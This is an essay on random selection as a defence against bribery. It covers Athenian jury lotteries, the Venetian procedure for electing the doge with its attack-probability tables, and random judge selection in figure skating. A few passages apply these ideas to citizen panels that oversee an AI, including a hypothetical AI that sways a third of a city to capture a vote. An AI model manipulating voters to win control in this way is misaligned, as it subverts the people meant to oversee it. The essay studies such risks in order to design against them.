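With 6,000 men in the pool and 500 on a jury, the ratio $N/k$ from the worked model is only 12. Suppose 40% of the pool would acquit a defendant, so he can expect 200 of the 500 votes. A tie meant acquittal in Athens, so he is 50 votes short. He has to bribe 50 men if he knows the jury, but about 600 of the 6,000 if he has to act before the draw. Even with those 600, he has only about an even chance of acquittal, because too few of his supporters may be drawn.

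Six hundred bribes would be expensive and hard to keep secret, but a very rich man might have managed it. The ratio could easily have been lower than 12, because nobody in the pool had to turn up on a given day. If the same 2,000 men came most mornings, a briber who knew them would have faced a ratio of 4 and needed about 200 bribes. Some ancient writers describe jurors as mostly poor and elderly, which, if true, would have helped him guess which men came regularly.

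The lottery alone therefore gave only moderate protection. If the city had held the same lottery a month before the trial and posted the names, the defendant would still have needed 50 bribes, but he would have had a month to find the 50 jurors most willing to take them. Because the jury was drawn on the morning of the trial, he had to bribe 50 men who were already on their way to their seats, and he couldn't be sure which court would try him until all the courts were full. The same-day verdict also limited his time, because jurors did not go home for a night between hearing the case and deciding it.

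A short exposure time would have been equally useless without the lottery. If Carawan is right, fifth-century jurors also heard and voted on a case within a day, but a litigant could learn who they were long before the trial.

Aristotle thought a few people are easier to corrupt than many, and the Athenians used 1,000 or 1,500 jurors for their most important cases. As in the worked model, larger juries made bribery harder mainly after the draw. With 1,500 jurors, the same defendant would need 150 bribes instead of 50 on the morning of the trial, but still about 600 if he bribed the pool in advance.

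The weakest part of the design was probably the yearly pool. Mogens Hansen, cited by Lanni, estimated that the courts needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each of 175 to 225 days a year. Shared evenly among the pool's 6,000 men, that is 44 to 75 days of service each. A politician or a group of friends who expected to be in court repeatedly could therefore cultivate the same jurors all year. Conover is persuaded by the evidence that political clubs could make it possible to bribe courts. Papakonstantinou lists the fixed pool among the system's weaknesses, along with the possibility that men from districts near the city were overrepresented, but does not think either fundamentally undermined the system.

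Instead of paying the whole pool, a litigant could also have promised money to whoever ended up on his jury. The Athenians seem to have recognised this problem. In Conover's chronology, they extended their general bribery law between 420 and 403 to cover people who corrupted others with promises as well as gifts.

### Ritual, redundancy and the people who ran the draw

Carawan remarks that the successive layers of chance seem redundant, and they are redundant against an outsider who bribes jurors beforehand. Once each juror has drawn a random counter, he is equally likely to be sent to any of the courts, so also assigning the magistrates at random does not change his chance of hearing a particular case.

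Victor Bers, another classicist, argued in a 2000 essay that much of the procedure was ritual. In Conover's summary, the display was meant to reassure Athenians not on the juries that the jurors were honest and that there were enough of them. Conover agrees that it was a ritual but thinks it also affected the jurors. The machine separated each man from his tribe and his section, and the coloured staffs and the procession to the courts then made him feel that he belonged to a public body with its own authority.

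Reassurance was probably worth having, and Venice would later surround a lottery with ceremony too. But the extra steps also protected the draw from the people running it. If a corrupt archon managed to pack the red court by slipping the right counters to fifty friends, the magistrates still had to be allotted. With three courts sitting, he had only one chance in three that the red court would get the case he cared about. If the city had wanted only a spectacle, it could have allotted the magistrates first. Conover counts four places where Aristotle says a step was meant to prevent corruption. Aristotle may have been repeating an official explanation, but the order of the steps fits it. Bers's view better explains the colours and the procession, though the colours also made it easier to spot a man in the wrong court.

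The Athenians had good reason to distrust whoever ran a lottery. Aristotle reports that the city once filled some offices by lot from each whole tribe and shared out others among the demes. The demes "used to sell the elections", so the city began drawing these offices from the whole tribe too, except for the members of the Council and the guards of the dockyards, which it left to the demes. Aristotle does not explain how the sales worked. A deme might have rigged the draw, or it might have arranged for only the buyer to enter. Either way, the lottery offered no protection because the people who controlled it were taking the money.

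Moving these draws to the tribe enlarged the pool and ended their control by a small community in which everyone knew everyone. If Carawan is right that jury selection also began in local centres, bringing the machines to the marketplace was a similar change.

Corruption could also affect who was in the jury pool. Only citizens could be jurors, and juries decided disputed claims to citizenship. In 346 BC, according to Conover, the city re-registered its entire citizen body because people feared that resident foreigners had got onto the rolls through corrupt trials. A fair draw would have been as likely to pick any such men as anyone else on the register.

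### Bribery after the reforms

Modern accounts disagree about how well this worked. *Life Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora*, a guide to the site, states that selection by lot, large juries and the random assignment of cases "precluded bribery or corruption". Conover calls the bribery of courts "a persistent and unsolved problem". In a guest post for the Global Anticorruption Blog, *Lessons from Athenians’ Efforts to Define Corruption* (2021), he writes that in his view the Athenians did not reduce bribery rates in general, though he credits them with strengthening their democracy.

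In 388 BC, when the Athenians drew letters on the day of the trial but perhaps not yet individual jurors, a prosecutor claimed that two men accused of embezzlement, Philocrates and Ergocles, had been boasting that they had bribed more than 2,100 potential jurors. If the pool was still 6,000, that was 35% of it, and a jury of 501 would have included about 175 of these men on average. The defendants would then have needed another 76 votes from the remaining 326 jurors, or fewer than one in four. The figure may well be exaggerated, but a briber who could not tell who would try him would have had to bribe about that many.

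The reports are fewer and vaguer after the city began to draw individual jurors. In 345 BC the orator Aeschines spoke of men accused of trying to bribe the assembly and the courts. Papakonstantinou also finds signs from the 340s and 330s that litigants tried to influence jurors in the short interval between the draw and the start of the trial. If these reports are typical, some litigants had given up on influencing the pool before the draw and instead tried to influence the jurors who had been drawn.

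Papakonstantinou concludes that bribing jurors on a large scale made little sense by then, given the morning draw, the size of the juries and the secret vote. He thinks any real attempts probably involved prominent trials where the public was divided and a litigant hoped swaying part of the jury would be enough. This is plausible, because a few votes matter most when the result is close. Lanni mentions two cases reportedly decided by a single vote, though speakers may have misreported the counts.

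There is too little evidence to measure the effect of the reforms. Historians depend largely on about a hundred surviving courtroom speeches. Bers and Lanni, in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*, warn that these almost never include both sides of a case and that the outcome is rarely known. Speakers had strong reason to accuse their opponents of bribery, and successful bribers would have wanted to keep quiet. The penalty for bribing a court was death, but Conover knows of no juror who stood trial for taking a bribe. That could mean that few jurors took bribes, that prosecutors could not prove it, or that the records of such trials are lost. There is also no count of bribes from before the reforms to use as a baseline.

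### Winning over the whole city

Litigants who could not reach their jurors in advance had other ways to try to influence them, and some used magic. Papakonstantinou studied lead tablets on which Athenians wrote curses against their opponents, three of which appear to refer to jurors. In one, from the fourth century, the writer asks the god Palaimon to make a man called Aristophanes and his supporters seem to the jurors to be saying unjust things. The writer did not need to name any jurors, so drawing them by lot did not prevent the curse.

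A more practical method for wealthy Athenians was to pay for public services and then list them in court as proof of good character and a reason for the jury to return the favour. Any jury would consist of people who had benefited. The statesman Cimon let anyone from his deme come to his house for a daily allowance and left his estate unfenced so that people could help themselves to the fruit.

Pericles was not rich enough to match the gifts of his rival Cimon. According to Aristotle, an adviser told him to give the people their own property, and he introduced pay for jurors to win popular favour. The pay also helped the courts by allowing poorer men to serve. But because it went to whoever sat on a jury, drawing the jurors later would not have reduced the goodwill it bought him.

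## Venice: the ten-round election of the doge

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, through ten rounds of lots and votes. As in Athens, nobody could know beforehand who the deciders would be. But Venice relied on small committees, repeated draws and locked doors, where Athens had used large juries that voted the same day.

### Nine rounds to choose the electors

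A popular assembly elected the doge until 1172, when the assassination of Doge Vitale II Michiel prompted a reform. According to *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019), the right to vote then passed to eleven men appointed by the Great Council, an assembly of nobles. From 1178 the Council named only four men. They chose forty electors, each approved by at least three of the four, and the forty elected the doge by simple majority. Anyone who won over three of the four could therefore pick all forty. The forty could also tie, as they did in 1229, so the city added a forty-first elector.

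The 1268 reform kept the forty-one but put five lotteries in the way of anyone who wanted to choose them.

| Round | Method | Who emerges | Approvals required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from Great Council members aged 30 or over | 30 | none |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | none |
| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | none |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | none |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | none |
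| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | the doge | 25 of 41 |

The chronicle reprinted in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the first election under these rules, which Lorenzo Tiepolo won. Every member of the Great Council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls contained a slip of parchment with the word "Lector". Officials broke the balls open in front of everybody. The thirty men with slips drew again to leave nine, who went into a room and chose forty others. The chronicle differs slightly from modern accounts. In it, the fifth round has eight approvals instead of nine, and the nine can choose men from outside the Council.

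*Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2011) describes the rules for the rounds. In the third round, four of the nine men nominated five people each and the other five nominated four each, and every nominee needed seven approvals. When a man was drawn by lot, officials removed his relatives from the rest of that round. Nobody who had served on a committee of nine, eleven or twelve could be one of the final forty-one.

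The Venetians brought back the reasons that Dowlen's "blind break" excludes, because the men who remained in a college after each lot named people they thought fit. The high approval thresholds stopped them from simply naming their friends. The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, noticed that the threshold in every round but the last was three-quarters of the college, rounded up. Three small factions could therefore never reach it without the largest one.

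### Bribing men who might never serve

Mowbray and Gollmann give the number of nobles in the draw in 1268 as 480, so each had a one in 53 chance of being among the first nine. Even if one of the nine had been bribed, he could not vote for the doge, because the rules barred him from being one of the forty-one electors. He could only help choose forty men. Twelve of those would choose twenty-five, nine of those would choose forty-five, and eleven of those would choose the electors. A briber had to trust the men at every stage or bribe so much of the Council that each stage would probably include enough of his supporters.

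Other Italian cities also drew electors by lot. Uckelman and Uckelman's *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections* analyzes the 1264 code of Vicenza, which set up a council of twelve elders. Eight electors drawn by lot controlled four of the seats. To be certain of a majority of those electors, a briber would have had to bribe all but three of the people in the draw. The guilds controlled the other eight seats without a lottery, and Uckelman and Uckelman estimate that 21 bribes would have secured seven of them, enough to control the council.

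In Venice, nobody knew who the first nine would be until the lots were drawn, but it then took another three days on average to reach the forty-one. The city therefore locked the electors in a wing of the ducal palace until they had chosen a doge. Molinari reports that it boarded over the windows, set up a kitchen and beds, and forbade all contact with people outside. Campaigning was also a crime against the state.

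An average election took about four days in the fourteenth century, but twelve in the first half of the seventeenth. The longest, in 1618, took thirty days to elect Nicolò Donà. By Athenian standards, this gave people a long time to try to influence the electors, and only the electors' isolation made it tolerable. Bologna and Siena, more like Athens, required electors to vote immediately after they were chosen.

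Isolation suited Venice because the electors had sat in council with the candidates for years and needed little outside information. The transport panel would still need the AI's figures, however isolated it was.

The voting rounds probably made the electors easier to predict than a pure lottery would have. A briber could not guess who would be drawn as the first nine, but he could guess that almost any nine nobles would name certain prominent men, and cultivate those. Molinari says intrigue continued but serious scandals were rare and occurred mainly in the republic's years of decline. According to Italy On This Day, Paolo Renier was rumoured to have bought the election when he became doge in 1779 with 40 of the 41 votes on the first ballot. Such a lopsided vote could have resulted from bribery or from the lack of a serious rival.

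### What a faction of 30% could expect

Mowbray and Gollmann measured the procedure's resilience as the share of voters an attacker must corrupt to have a given chance of installing his candidate. They assumed two factions with one candidate each. A corrupted voter joins the attacker's faction and votes with it in every round. If a faction has enough members in a college to reach the approval threshold, it fills the next college with as many of its own people as it can. If neither has enough, they bargain, and the next college keeps roughly the same balance between them. A simple majority of the forty-one then picks the doge. The model leaves out the rule against relatives serving together.

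Under these assumptions, the nine men left after the second lot matter most. A faction with seven of them can fill the college of forty by itself, and every later lot then draws from its own members. A faction with two or fewer has lost. With three to six seats it has to bargain, and the later lots decide. In a large electorate, a faction with a share $q$ of the voters wins with probability

$$d=\sum_{i=0}^{9}a_i\binom{9}{i}q^i(1-q)^{9-i},$$

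where $a_i$ is its chance of winning once it holds $i$ of the nine seats. For a faction with 30% of the electorate, the sum works out as follows.

| Seats among the first nine | How often this happens | Chance of winning from there | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 46.3% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 19.6% | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 17.2% | 39.3% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 7.4% | 60.7% | 4.5 points |
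| 6 | 2.1% | 80.5% | 1.7 points |
| 7–9 | 0.4% | 100% | 0.4 points |

The faction therefore wins about 18.5% of the time. It would always lose a simple majority vote, and it would win 30% of the time under lottery voting, where one randomly drawn ballot decides. Mowbray and Gollmann compare the same three systems, and their formula gives these chances for factions of other sizes.

| Share of voters the attacker controls | Simple majority | Venetian procedure | One random ballot |
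|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 51% | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% | 80% |

Drawing lots made it much harder to be certain of capturing the election. An attacker with 51% of the voters would be sure of winning a majority vote but had little better than an even chance in Venice. To be 90% sure of winning, he needed about 77% of the voters. To be completely sure in an electorate of 480, he needed 460 voters, compared with 241 in a simple majority vote, because with any fewer his opponents could form a majority of the forty-one.

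But the lots also gave an attacker with minority support a chance of winning, which a majority vote would have denied him. Which system is safer depends on how many people an attacker can win over. If an AI could sway a third of a city but never half, a vote of the whole city would stop it, while the Venetian procedure would sometimes let it win. Repeated elections increase that risk. Venice elected a doge about once every seven years, but a faction that kept 30% support through ten yearly elections would have about an 87% chance of winning at least one.

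Much of the minority's chance comes from the small size of the early committees. If Venice had drawn forty-one electors directly from a large electorate and let a simple majority decide, a 30% faction would have won only about 0.4% of the time. A sample of nine often gives such a faction three or four seats, and the other side then has to bargain to meet the high thresholds. Mowbray and Gollmann also tested shorter versions of the procedure and found that each extra pair of rounds raised the minority's chances by less than the pair before. They concluded that going from ten rounds to twelve would make little difference.

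They also asked what size of faction would be best to join if a winning doge split a fixed reward among his supporters. Under majority rule, the best faction has just over half the voters, because adding more only shrinks each member's share. With one random ballot, smaller factions are always better. With the Venetian procedure and 480 voters, the best size is 357, or about three-quarters of them. A noble who wanted to be on the winning side therefore had a reason to help build a broad coalition.

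Real elections often had more than two candidates. Mowbray and Gollmann simulated these by giving each noble a random list of ten favourites and having colleges pick people with similar tastes. They repeated the election 10,000 times with the same preferences, changing only the lots. In each of three experiments, one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 times, although the random lists gave nobody a large initial lead. The procedure seems to have amplified small advantages, which would help a divided council agree on a candidate. It would presumably also amplify a small advantage that a candidate's supporters had bought.

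### The same odds as protection for minorities

Molinari considers a similar effect a merit. The Venetian nobility had two rival clans, the old houses and the new ones, which often fought over the dogeship. Under simple majority rule, the larger clan could have won every time. In her view, giving the smaller clan a chance helped prevent any single house or clan from seizing power permanently.

Her model has one lottery and one vote. An assembly draws $c$ delegates by lot, and a candidate needs $t$ of their votes to win outright. If neither side reaches $t$, each wins with a probability equal to its share of the delegates. She proves that a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly. This chance rises with the threshold and equals the minority's share when the delegates must be unanimous. With nine delegates from a large assembly, a 30% minority wins about 10% of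 the time if five votes are enough, 22% if seven are needed and 30% if all nine must agree.

The results for high thresholds depend heavily on the rule for deadlocks. Molinari concedes there is no obvious way to predict how a deadlocked committee would decide. A real committee might agree on a third candidate or give in to whichever side was more stubborn, which could change the minority's chance considerably.

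Her argument about bribery depends less on that assumption. Suppose all 100 members of an assembly vote, with no lottery, and a candidate needs 80 votes to win. A minority of 20 is powerless, because the other 80 can win on their own. If one more person joins the minority, it can block every candidate, and in the model its chance of winning jumps from zero to 21%. That person is worth a large bribe. When a lottery chooses the voters, the minority's chance rises smoothly with its size, so winning over one person matters less.

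Molinari's minority and Mowbray and Gollmann's attacker can have the same odds, because the procedure treats 30% of nobles who honestly prefer a candidate the same as 30% who have taken his money. Anyone who adopts such a system to protect minorities therefore also protects whoever can buy or persuade a minority.

Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that once a minority had 138 of the 480 voters, it was more likely than not that at some stage neither faction could reach the threshold alone. The majority then had to negotiate, and the minority could ask for favours even if its candidate was going to lose. A briber who controlled 138 voters would have had the same bargaining power.

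### The boy who drew the lots

All these calculations assume a fair draw. Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to attack the election was through the person drawing the lots. At first this was an appointed noble. In 1328 the city gave the job to a boy called the *balotino*, presumably because the noble might cheat. On election day the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed in St Mark's Basilica, and the first boy he saw afterwards became the *balotino*. But the chronicle of Tiepolo's election has an eleven-year-old child drawing the later lots in 1268, so the reform may have changed how the city found the child more than who drew the lots.

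Choosing the boy by a chance encounter made it pointless to bribe any particular boy, unless somebody could arrange the encounter. Everyone knew where and when it would happen. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to favour it and placed him outside the basilica at the right moment. They suggest that several nobles should have chosen the place together at the last minute, and that the Council should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased.

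Even a little cheating would have greatly improved a faction's chances. By their formula, a faction with 30% of the voters that secured just one of the first nine seats would have raised its chance of winning from 18.5% to about 29%. To gain as much by bribing voters before the draw, it would have had to win over another 7% of the electorate, or about 35 men out of 480. A faction that could fix seven of the nine seats would have won outright, because the three later lotteries would only have drawn from people it had already chosen. In Athens, by contrast, a corrupt official who packed a court still had to wait for a separate draw to decide which case it would hear.

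Even without cheating, some members could be more likely to be drawn than others. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that Venice went from 480 to thirty and then to nine, instead of straight to nine, because 480 balls are hard to mix thoroughly in one urn. Thirty are much easier to mix, so the second lottery could partly make up for poor mixing in the first. Digital lotteries can go further by combining several sources of randomness, so that the draw is random as long as one of the sources is.

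### Tactics among the forty-one

The lots also did not prevent manipulation once the final electors had met. In 1423 Francesco Foscari was an outsider for the dogeship. Of the 41 electors, 17 approved him in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth, which made him doge. His supporters were said to have deliberately voted in the early ballots for a candidate nobody wanted, which encouraged others to vote for Foscari, and then to have suddenly switched to him themselves. He held office for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

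The allegation may be unfair, but the tactic was possible. At first, electors considered candidates one after another, so a vote on one man could affect the next man's chances. Venice later switched to voting on all the candidates at once. An elector could then approve an unpopular candidate without helping anyone he disliked, which left less reason for tactical voting. Mowbray and Gollmann presume that the change came after 1423, and they speculate that the favourite, Admiral Pietro Loredan, might have won had it come earlier.

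Walsh and Xia studied whether a lottery can protect an election by making strategic voting too difficult to plan. A strategic voter who votes before the draw must work out how each possible vote would change a candidate's chances. Walsh and Xia proved that, for some voting rules, even deciding whether those chances exceed a given level is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. However, they warn that difficult cases may be rare. With two factions, as in Mowbray and Gollmann's model, the calculation takes only a few lines of arithmetic. It would be unwise to rely on this difficulty to stop an attacker with a lot of computing power.

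### A small circle of families

The procedure drew its first electors from the Great Council, a narrow pool that became more exclusive after 1297, when the city largely closed it to new families. Mowbray and Gollmann compared the list of doges with the Council's membership and found that 70 of the 75 doges elected under the 1268 rules came from families that already had a seat in 1297, although 532 families sat on the Council between that year and the end of the republic. More than a third came from the 24 families traditionally regarded as the city's founders. The families seated in 1297 kept their hold on the office even though almost a quarter of them had died out by 1400.

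*Why lot* (2017) argues that the Italian cities used lots to fight faction, as Athens had, by keeping personal and group bonds from becoming too strong. In Venice, lots may have helped the leading families share the dogeship, since none could count on winning it. The lots gave the city's other inhabitants no say in who won.

A small pool whose members serve for life also leaves time to build influence within it. A family that had married into many noble houses didn't need to know which nobles the lot would pick, because it would probably have relatives or friends among them. Merelo (2022), in *What is a good doge?*, mapped the marriages of doges and found a connected core of families, with the Dandolo, Morosini, Priuli and Contarini the most central. The data cover only doges and their wives, so they cannot show whether marriages helped families win elections or followed from their earlier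 success.

It is also unclear whether the lots ended dynasties, because no doge had followed a relative for about two hundred years when the lotteries began in 1268. Seven of the 43 doges before that date came from the previous doge's family, compared with two of the 75 afterwards, both brothers of their predecessors. All seven earlier cases happened before the middle of the eleventh century, when Venice stopped doges from appointing a co-regent who would succeed them.

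### Security theatre and a stable republic

A much simpler procedure would have worked almost as well. Mowbray and Gollmann describe one with seven rounds, in which lots repeatedly reduce the college to nine and votes enlarge it to 45. In their model, a minority's chances of winning and the share of voters an attacker must corrupt differ from the Venetian figures by less than 0.001. They suspect the extra complexity was partly "security theatre", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for public measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

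They also see benefits in the long ritual. It let the nobles show one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey whoever won, at a time when feuds between noble families were ruining other Italian cities. It also reassured merchants who traded with Venice. The display continued after the vote with days of processions and parties. In a sixteenth-century engraving of the Palm Sunday parade, the *balotino* walks beside the Grand Chancellor in what seems to be a special costume.

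The historian Wolfson, whom Walsh and Xia quote, thought the purpose was to make the system "so complicated that all possibility of corruption should be eliminated". The two explanations are compatible. The Venetians had no theory of probability and could not have known that seven rounds would be enough. Extra rounds may also have hindered bribers in ways the model leaves out. In the model, every corrupted voter stays loyal to the end, but a real briber had to worry at each stage that somebody would take the money and then name an honest man.

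Coggins and Perali (1998) argue in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* that the final round helped the republic survive for so long. They relate its requirement of 25 votes out of 41 to a theorem that, under certain conditions on voters' preferences, a large enough threshold yields a single winner whom no rival could beat. Molinari suggested in the abstract of her working paper (2018) that lots and high thresholds "may have contributed" to Venice's stability, but the abstract of the published version leaves that out.

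One city's history cannot settle the matter, especially as Venice did many other things that could explain its survival. The law gave the doge little power and kept him from profiting from his office, and he had to pay some state expenses himself. Merelo also mentions the separation of powers between the city's institutions. Electors seem to have preferred old men, too, and doges elected under the 1268 rules served for less than seven years on average, compared with more than eleven before. All this made the office less valuable, which would reduce the incentive to bribe electors under any voting system.

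High thresholds can also be dangerous where rival groups will not compromise. Molinari contrasts Venice with Genoa, another maritime republic, whose rigid clans found it so hard to cooperate that the city more than once turned to an outside power to restore order. The Venetian rules depended on nobles being willing to bargain, so the city's stability may have helped the procedure last as much as the procedure helped keep the city stable. The procedure did not satisfy everyone. In 1310, 42 years after Lorenzo Tiepolo's election, Bajamonte Tiepolo led a group of nobles in an armed attempt to overthrow the government.

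## Figure skating: counting the marks of a random subset of judges

In the season after the 2002 Winter Olympics, a computer began choosing at random which judges' marks would count in major figure-skating competitions. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, introduced this lottery after a vote-trading scandal and made the marks anonymous at the same time. Because skating publishes detailed scores, statisticians could study the effects of both changes, which they can't do for the lotteries in Athens or Venice.

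### A deal at Salt Lake City

Nine judges marked the pairs event at Salt Lake City in 2002. According to EBSCO's *French Judge Admits Favoring Russian Figure Skaters*, five placed the Russians Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze first, and four preferred the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier. One of the five, the French judge Marie-Reine Le Gougne, admitted inflating the Russians' marks under pressure from her federation, in exchange for Russian support in the ice dance, but later retracted the admission. Time magazine noted that the ice dance was France's only real chance of a skating gold.

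The judges split five to four, so Le Gougne's vote was pivotal. The Canadians received gold medals too, and Le Gougne and the head of the French federation, Didier Gailhaguet, were suspended.

### Fourteen judges, nine marks

Under the interim rules that followed, fourteen judges marked each performance and the computer picked nine of them. An ISU release carried by Sportcal, a sports-business news service, described a trial of this "secret and random selection of judges" at Oberstdorf in Germany and said skaters, officials and coaches liked it immediately. But by March 2003, The Christian Science Monitor's *Triple salchows, toe loops* described a revolt by officials, coaches and skaters who wanted to leave the ISU, partly over the scoring changes.

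The ISU adopted permanent rules in June 2004, by 43 of a possible 54 votes. Sportcal's *Major Decisions Taken at 50th ISU Congress* reports that up to twelve judges marked, the computer selected nine of them, and the highest and lowest of those nine marks were dropped, leaving seven. Newsday's *Statistics say skating judges still don't have it right* describes a later version in which the computer ignored two of nine judges.

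| Rules | Judges marking | Marks left after the draw | Judges' names published with their marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, 2002 | 9 | no draw | yes |
| Interim, 2002–2004 | 14 | 9 | no |
| From 2004 | 12 | 9 | no |
| Later version | 9 | 7 | no |
| From 2016/17 | up to 9 | no draw | yes |

It is less clear when the computer chose the nine judges. In a fan-forum thread, *Statistical error in judging*, one contributor wrote that they were picked before the event began. This is thin evidence, but if the contributor is right, the ISU drew the judges early and kept the result secret. A secret early draw makes it as hard to bribe the right judge as a late draw does, until somebody with access to the computer leaks the result.

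### How little the draw diluted a deal

Skating is a hard test for a lottery because there were few judges and everybody at the rink knew who they were. The ratio $N/k$ was 14/9, or about 1.6, compared with 12 in Athens.

Suppose a pair wins if most of the nine counting judges prefer it, and the honest preferences of all fourteen judges split seven to seven. Each pair then has an even chance. If a deal changes one judge's vote, the pair it favours has a 76% chance of winning. Changing two votes raises that to 94%, and changing three makes victory certain. At Salt Lake City, changing one judge's vote could change the result, so the draw did make a deal less reliable. But a federation with two or three friends among the fourteen could still expect to win.

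The draw did even less once the ISU began averaging points in 2004. Suppose one of twelve judges gives a favoured skater 12 points too many. If every mark counts, the average rises by one point. If the computer counts nine marks at random, the biased mark has a three-in-four chance of being counted, which would raise the average by 1.33 points. The expected gain is still exactly one point, so ignoring three judges at random does not dilute the bias, although having twelve judges instead of nine does.

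This calculation leaves out the rule that drops the highest and lowest marks, but that rule matters little. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, calculate that on a nine-judge panel about 97% of a typical judge's bias remains after this rule is applied, because the biased mark is seldom the highest. A cautious federation might still dislike the uncertainty of the draw, but good and bad luck would even out for one that traded votes season after season.

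### Bias before and after the reform

The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested the reform in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014). According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, his data included 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when the ISU still published which judge gave each mark, and 23 from 2002 to 2004.

After the reform he could no longer see how a French judge had marked a French skater. He could still see which countries had a judge on the panel, so he measured how much better skaters did when a judge came from their own country. This advantage combines the judge's favouritism with any votes the judge obtained from colleagues. It grew slightly after the reform, the opposite of what the ISU had intended.

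Science News reports that Zitzewitz blames the anonymity. His comparison alone cannot prove this, because the larger panel, the random selection and the anonymity were all introduced together. Still, random selection should leave the expected advantage unchanged and a larger panel should reduce it, so if the advantage grew, individual judges had probably become more biased. Anonymity is the most likely reason, because it was the only change that made bias safer for them.

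To compare the two procedures, the ISU published the judges' names and counted all their marks at the Junior Grand Prix, a series for younger skaters. But the junior events differed from the senior ones in both respects, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the draw from that of anonymity either.

Comparing panels with and without a compatriot judge can also make the judge look more helpful than he or she was, because, as Liu and Shen point out, federations may be more likely to send a judge when they have a skater in good form. When Liu and Shen allowed for skaters' form in more recent data, their estimate of the favours judges do for colleagues' skaters fell by about half. This bias affects Zitzewitz's before-and-after comparison less, provided federations chose where to send judges in much the same way in both periods.

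### When the draw changed the result

The lottery made the results depend partly on luck. A panel of twelve judges has 220 possible subsets of nine, and John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, checked all of them for the women's short program at the 2006 European Championships. He told Scientific American, in *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*, that only 50 would have produced the same ranking of the skaters.

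That figure covers the whole field, so it counts even a swap between two skaters far down the list and does not mean that medals changed hands in three draws out of four. But Emerson also found that the fourth- and fifth-placed pairs at a later World Championships would have changed places if every mark had counted, and that in another case the draw altered who won a medal. He told Newsday that in a close competition "the skaters should feel it is the judges' evaluation that awarded medals".

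Zitzewitz made the same complaint in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), describing the average of nine marks out of twelve as the average of all twelve plus a random number. The size of that number depends on how much judges disagree. Liu and Shen estimate that in the free dance at the 2026 Olympics, the judges' totals for a single couple had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. With twelve judges who disagreed that much, ignoring three at random would typically move a couple's average by about 0.6 points, compared with the winners' lead of 0.97 points in that free dance.

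A city that draws 101 residents depends on luck in the same way, but nobody notices because the residents who were not drawn never vote. The skating judges had all marked the performance already, so Emerson could list the results that other draws would have given. That made the ISU's lottery unusually hard to defend, because the ISU discarded three of the twelve expert opinions it already had and gained little protection in return.

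### Hiding the judges from whom?

The case for anonymity was stronger. The ISU said in 2004 that it wanted to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges, and on Le Gougne's first account the influence had come from her own federation. A judge whose marks are secret can promise her federation what it wants and then mark honestly. If two judges agree to trade votes, neither can check that the other kept the deal. The Athenians' covered ballots worked on the same principle.

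A judge might have been able to prove her loyalty to her federation. Under the points system each judge gives a long series of marks, and the ISU still published them, though without names. The judge and her federation could in principle have agreed on an unusual sequence that would show which column of marks was hers.

Federations also had influence over judges because they chose which ones went to the Olympics. Zitzewitz had found that biased judges were more likely to be chosen in figure skating but less likely in ski jumping, where the international body chose the judges. A federation that has known a judge for years may be able to guess whether she is loyal without seeing her marks.

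Outsiders lacked this knowledge and had to rely on the published scores. According to Zitzewitz, the ISU altered online score sheets from earlier competitions to hide which judge had given which mark. After Emerson noticed that a draw had changed a medal, the ISU apparently began to scramble the order of the marks on its score sheets. Nobody could then follow one judge's marks from skater to skater, as Emerson's calculation requires. Zitzewitz could see no plausible purpose for this except to make it harder to find cases where the draw had changed a medal.

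Emerson suggested an external review board whose members could see every judge's name and marks, while the federations saw neither. This would preserve most of the protection and restore some of the scrutiny, but it would also create a small group of people worth cultivating.

How much a city would lose by keeping its panel's votes secret depends on what the panel is deciding. A skating judge's biased mark stands out because eight colleagues mark the same jump. A biased vote could stand out in a similar way when residents mark an AI's past year against a fixed standard. But when they choose between roads and buses, there is no correct answer to compare their votes with, and the AI would learn more from published votes than any auditor would.

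### After the names came back

In 2014 the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending anonymity. Around the Rings' *ISU Upholds Election Changes* (2021) reports that the proposal won a majority of the votes but still failed. The ISU dropped anonymity in June 2016. Its outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, opposed the decision because he feared that the collusion of 2002 could return, according to the Associated Press report *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union*.

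Liu and Shen studied the ten seasons since then, using marks from 620 judges at 172 competitions. In the first two seasons, judges scored skaters from their own federation higher than the rest of the panel did, by about 2.4% of a top score. This gap fell to 1.9% starting in 2018 and to 1.4% starting in 2021.

Publishing the names was not enough by itself, since the premium stayed level for two seasons, but it let outsiders look for bias. In early 2018 BuzzFeed News identified 27 judges who consistently favoured their own country's skaters, 16 of whom were among the 48 judges at that year's Olympics, according to The Comeback, a sports site. The ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at those Games and tightened its statistical checks on marks, then added more checks in 2021. Both falls in the premium coincide with these measures, although the ISU also changed the marking scale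 in 2018.

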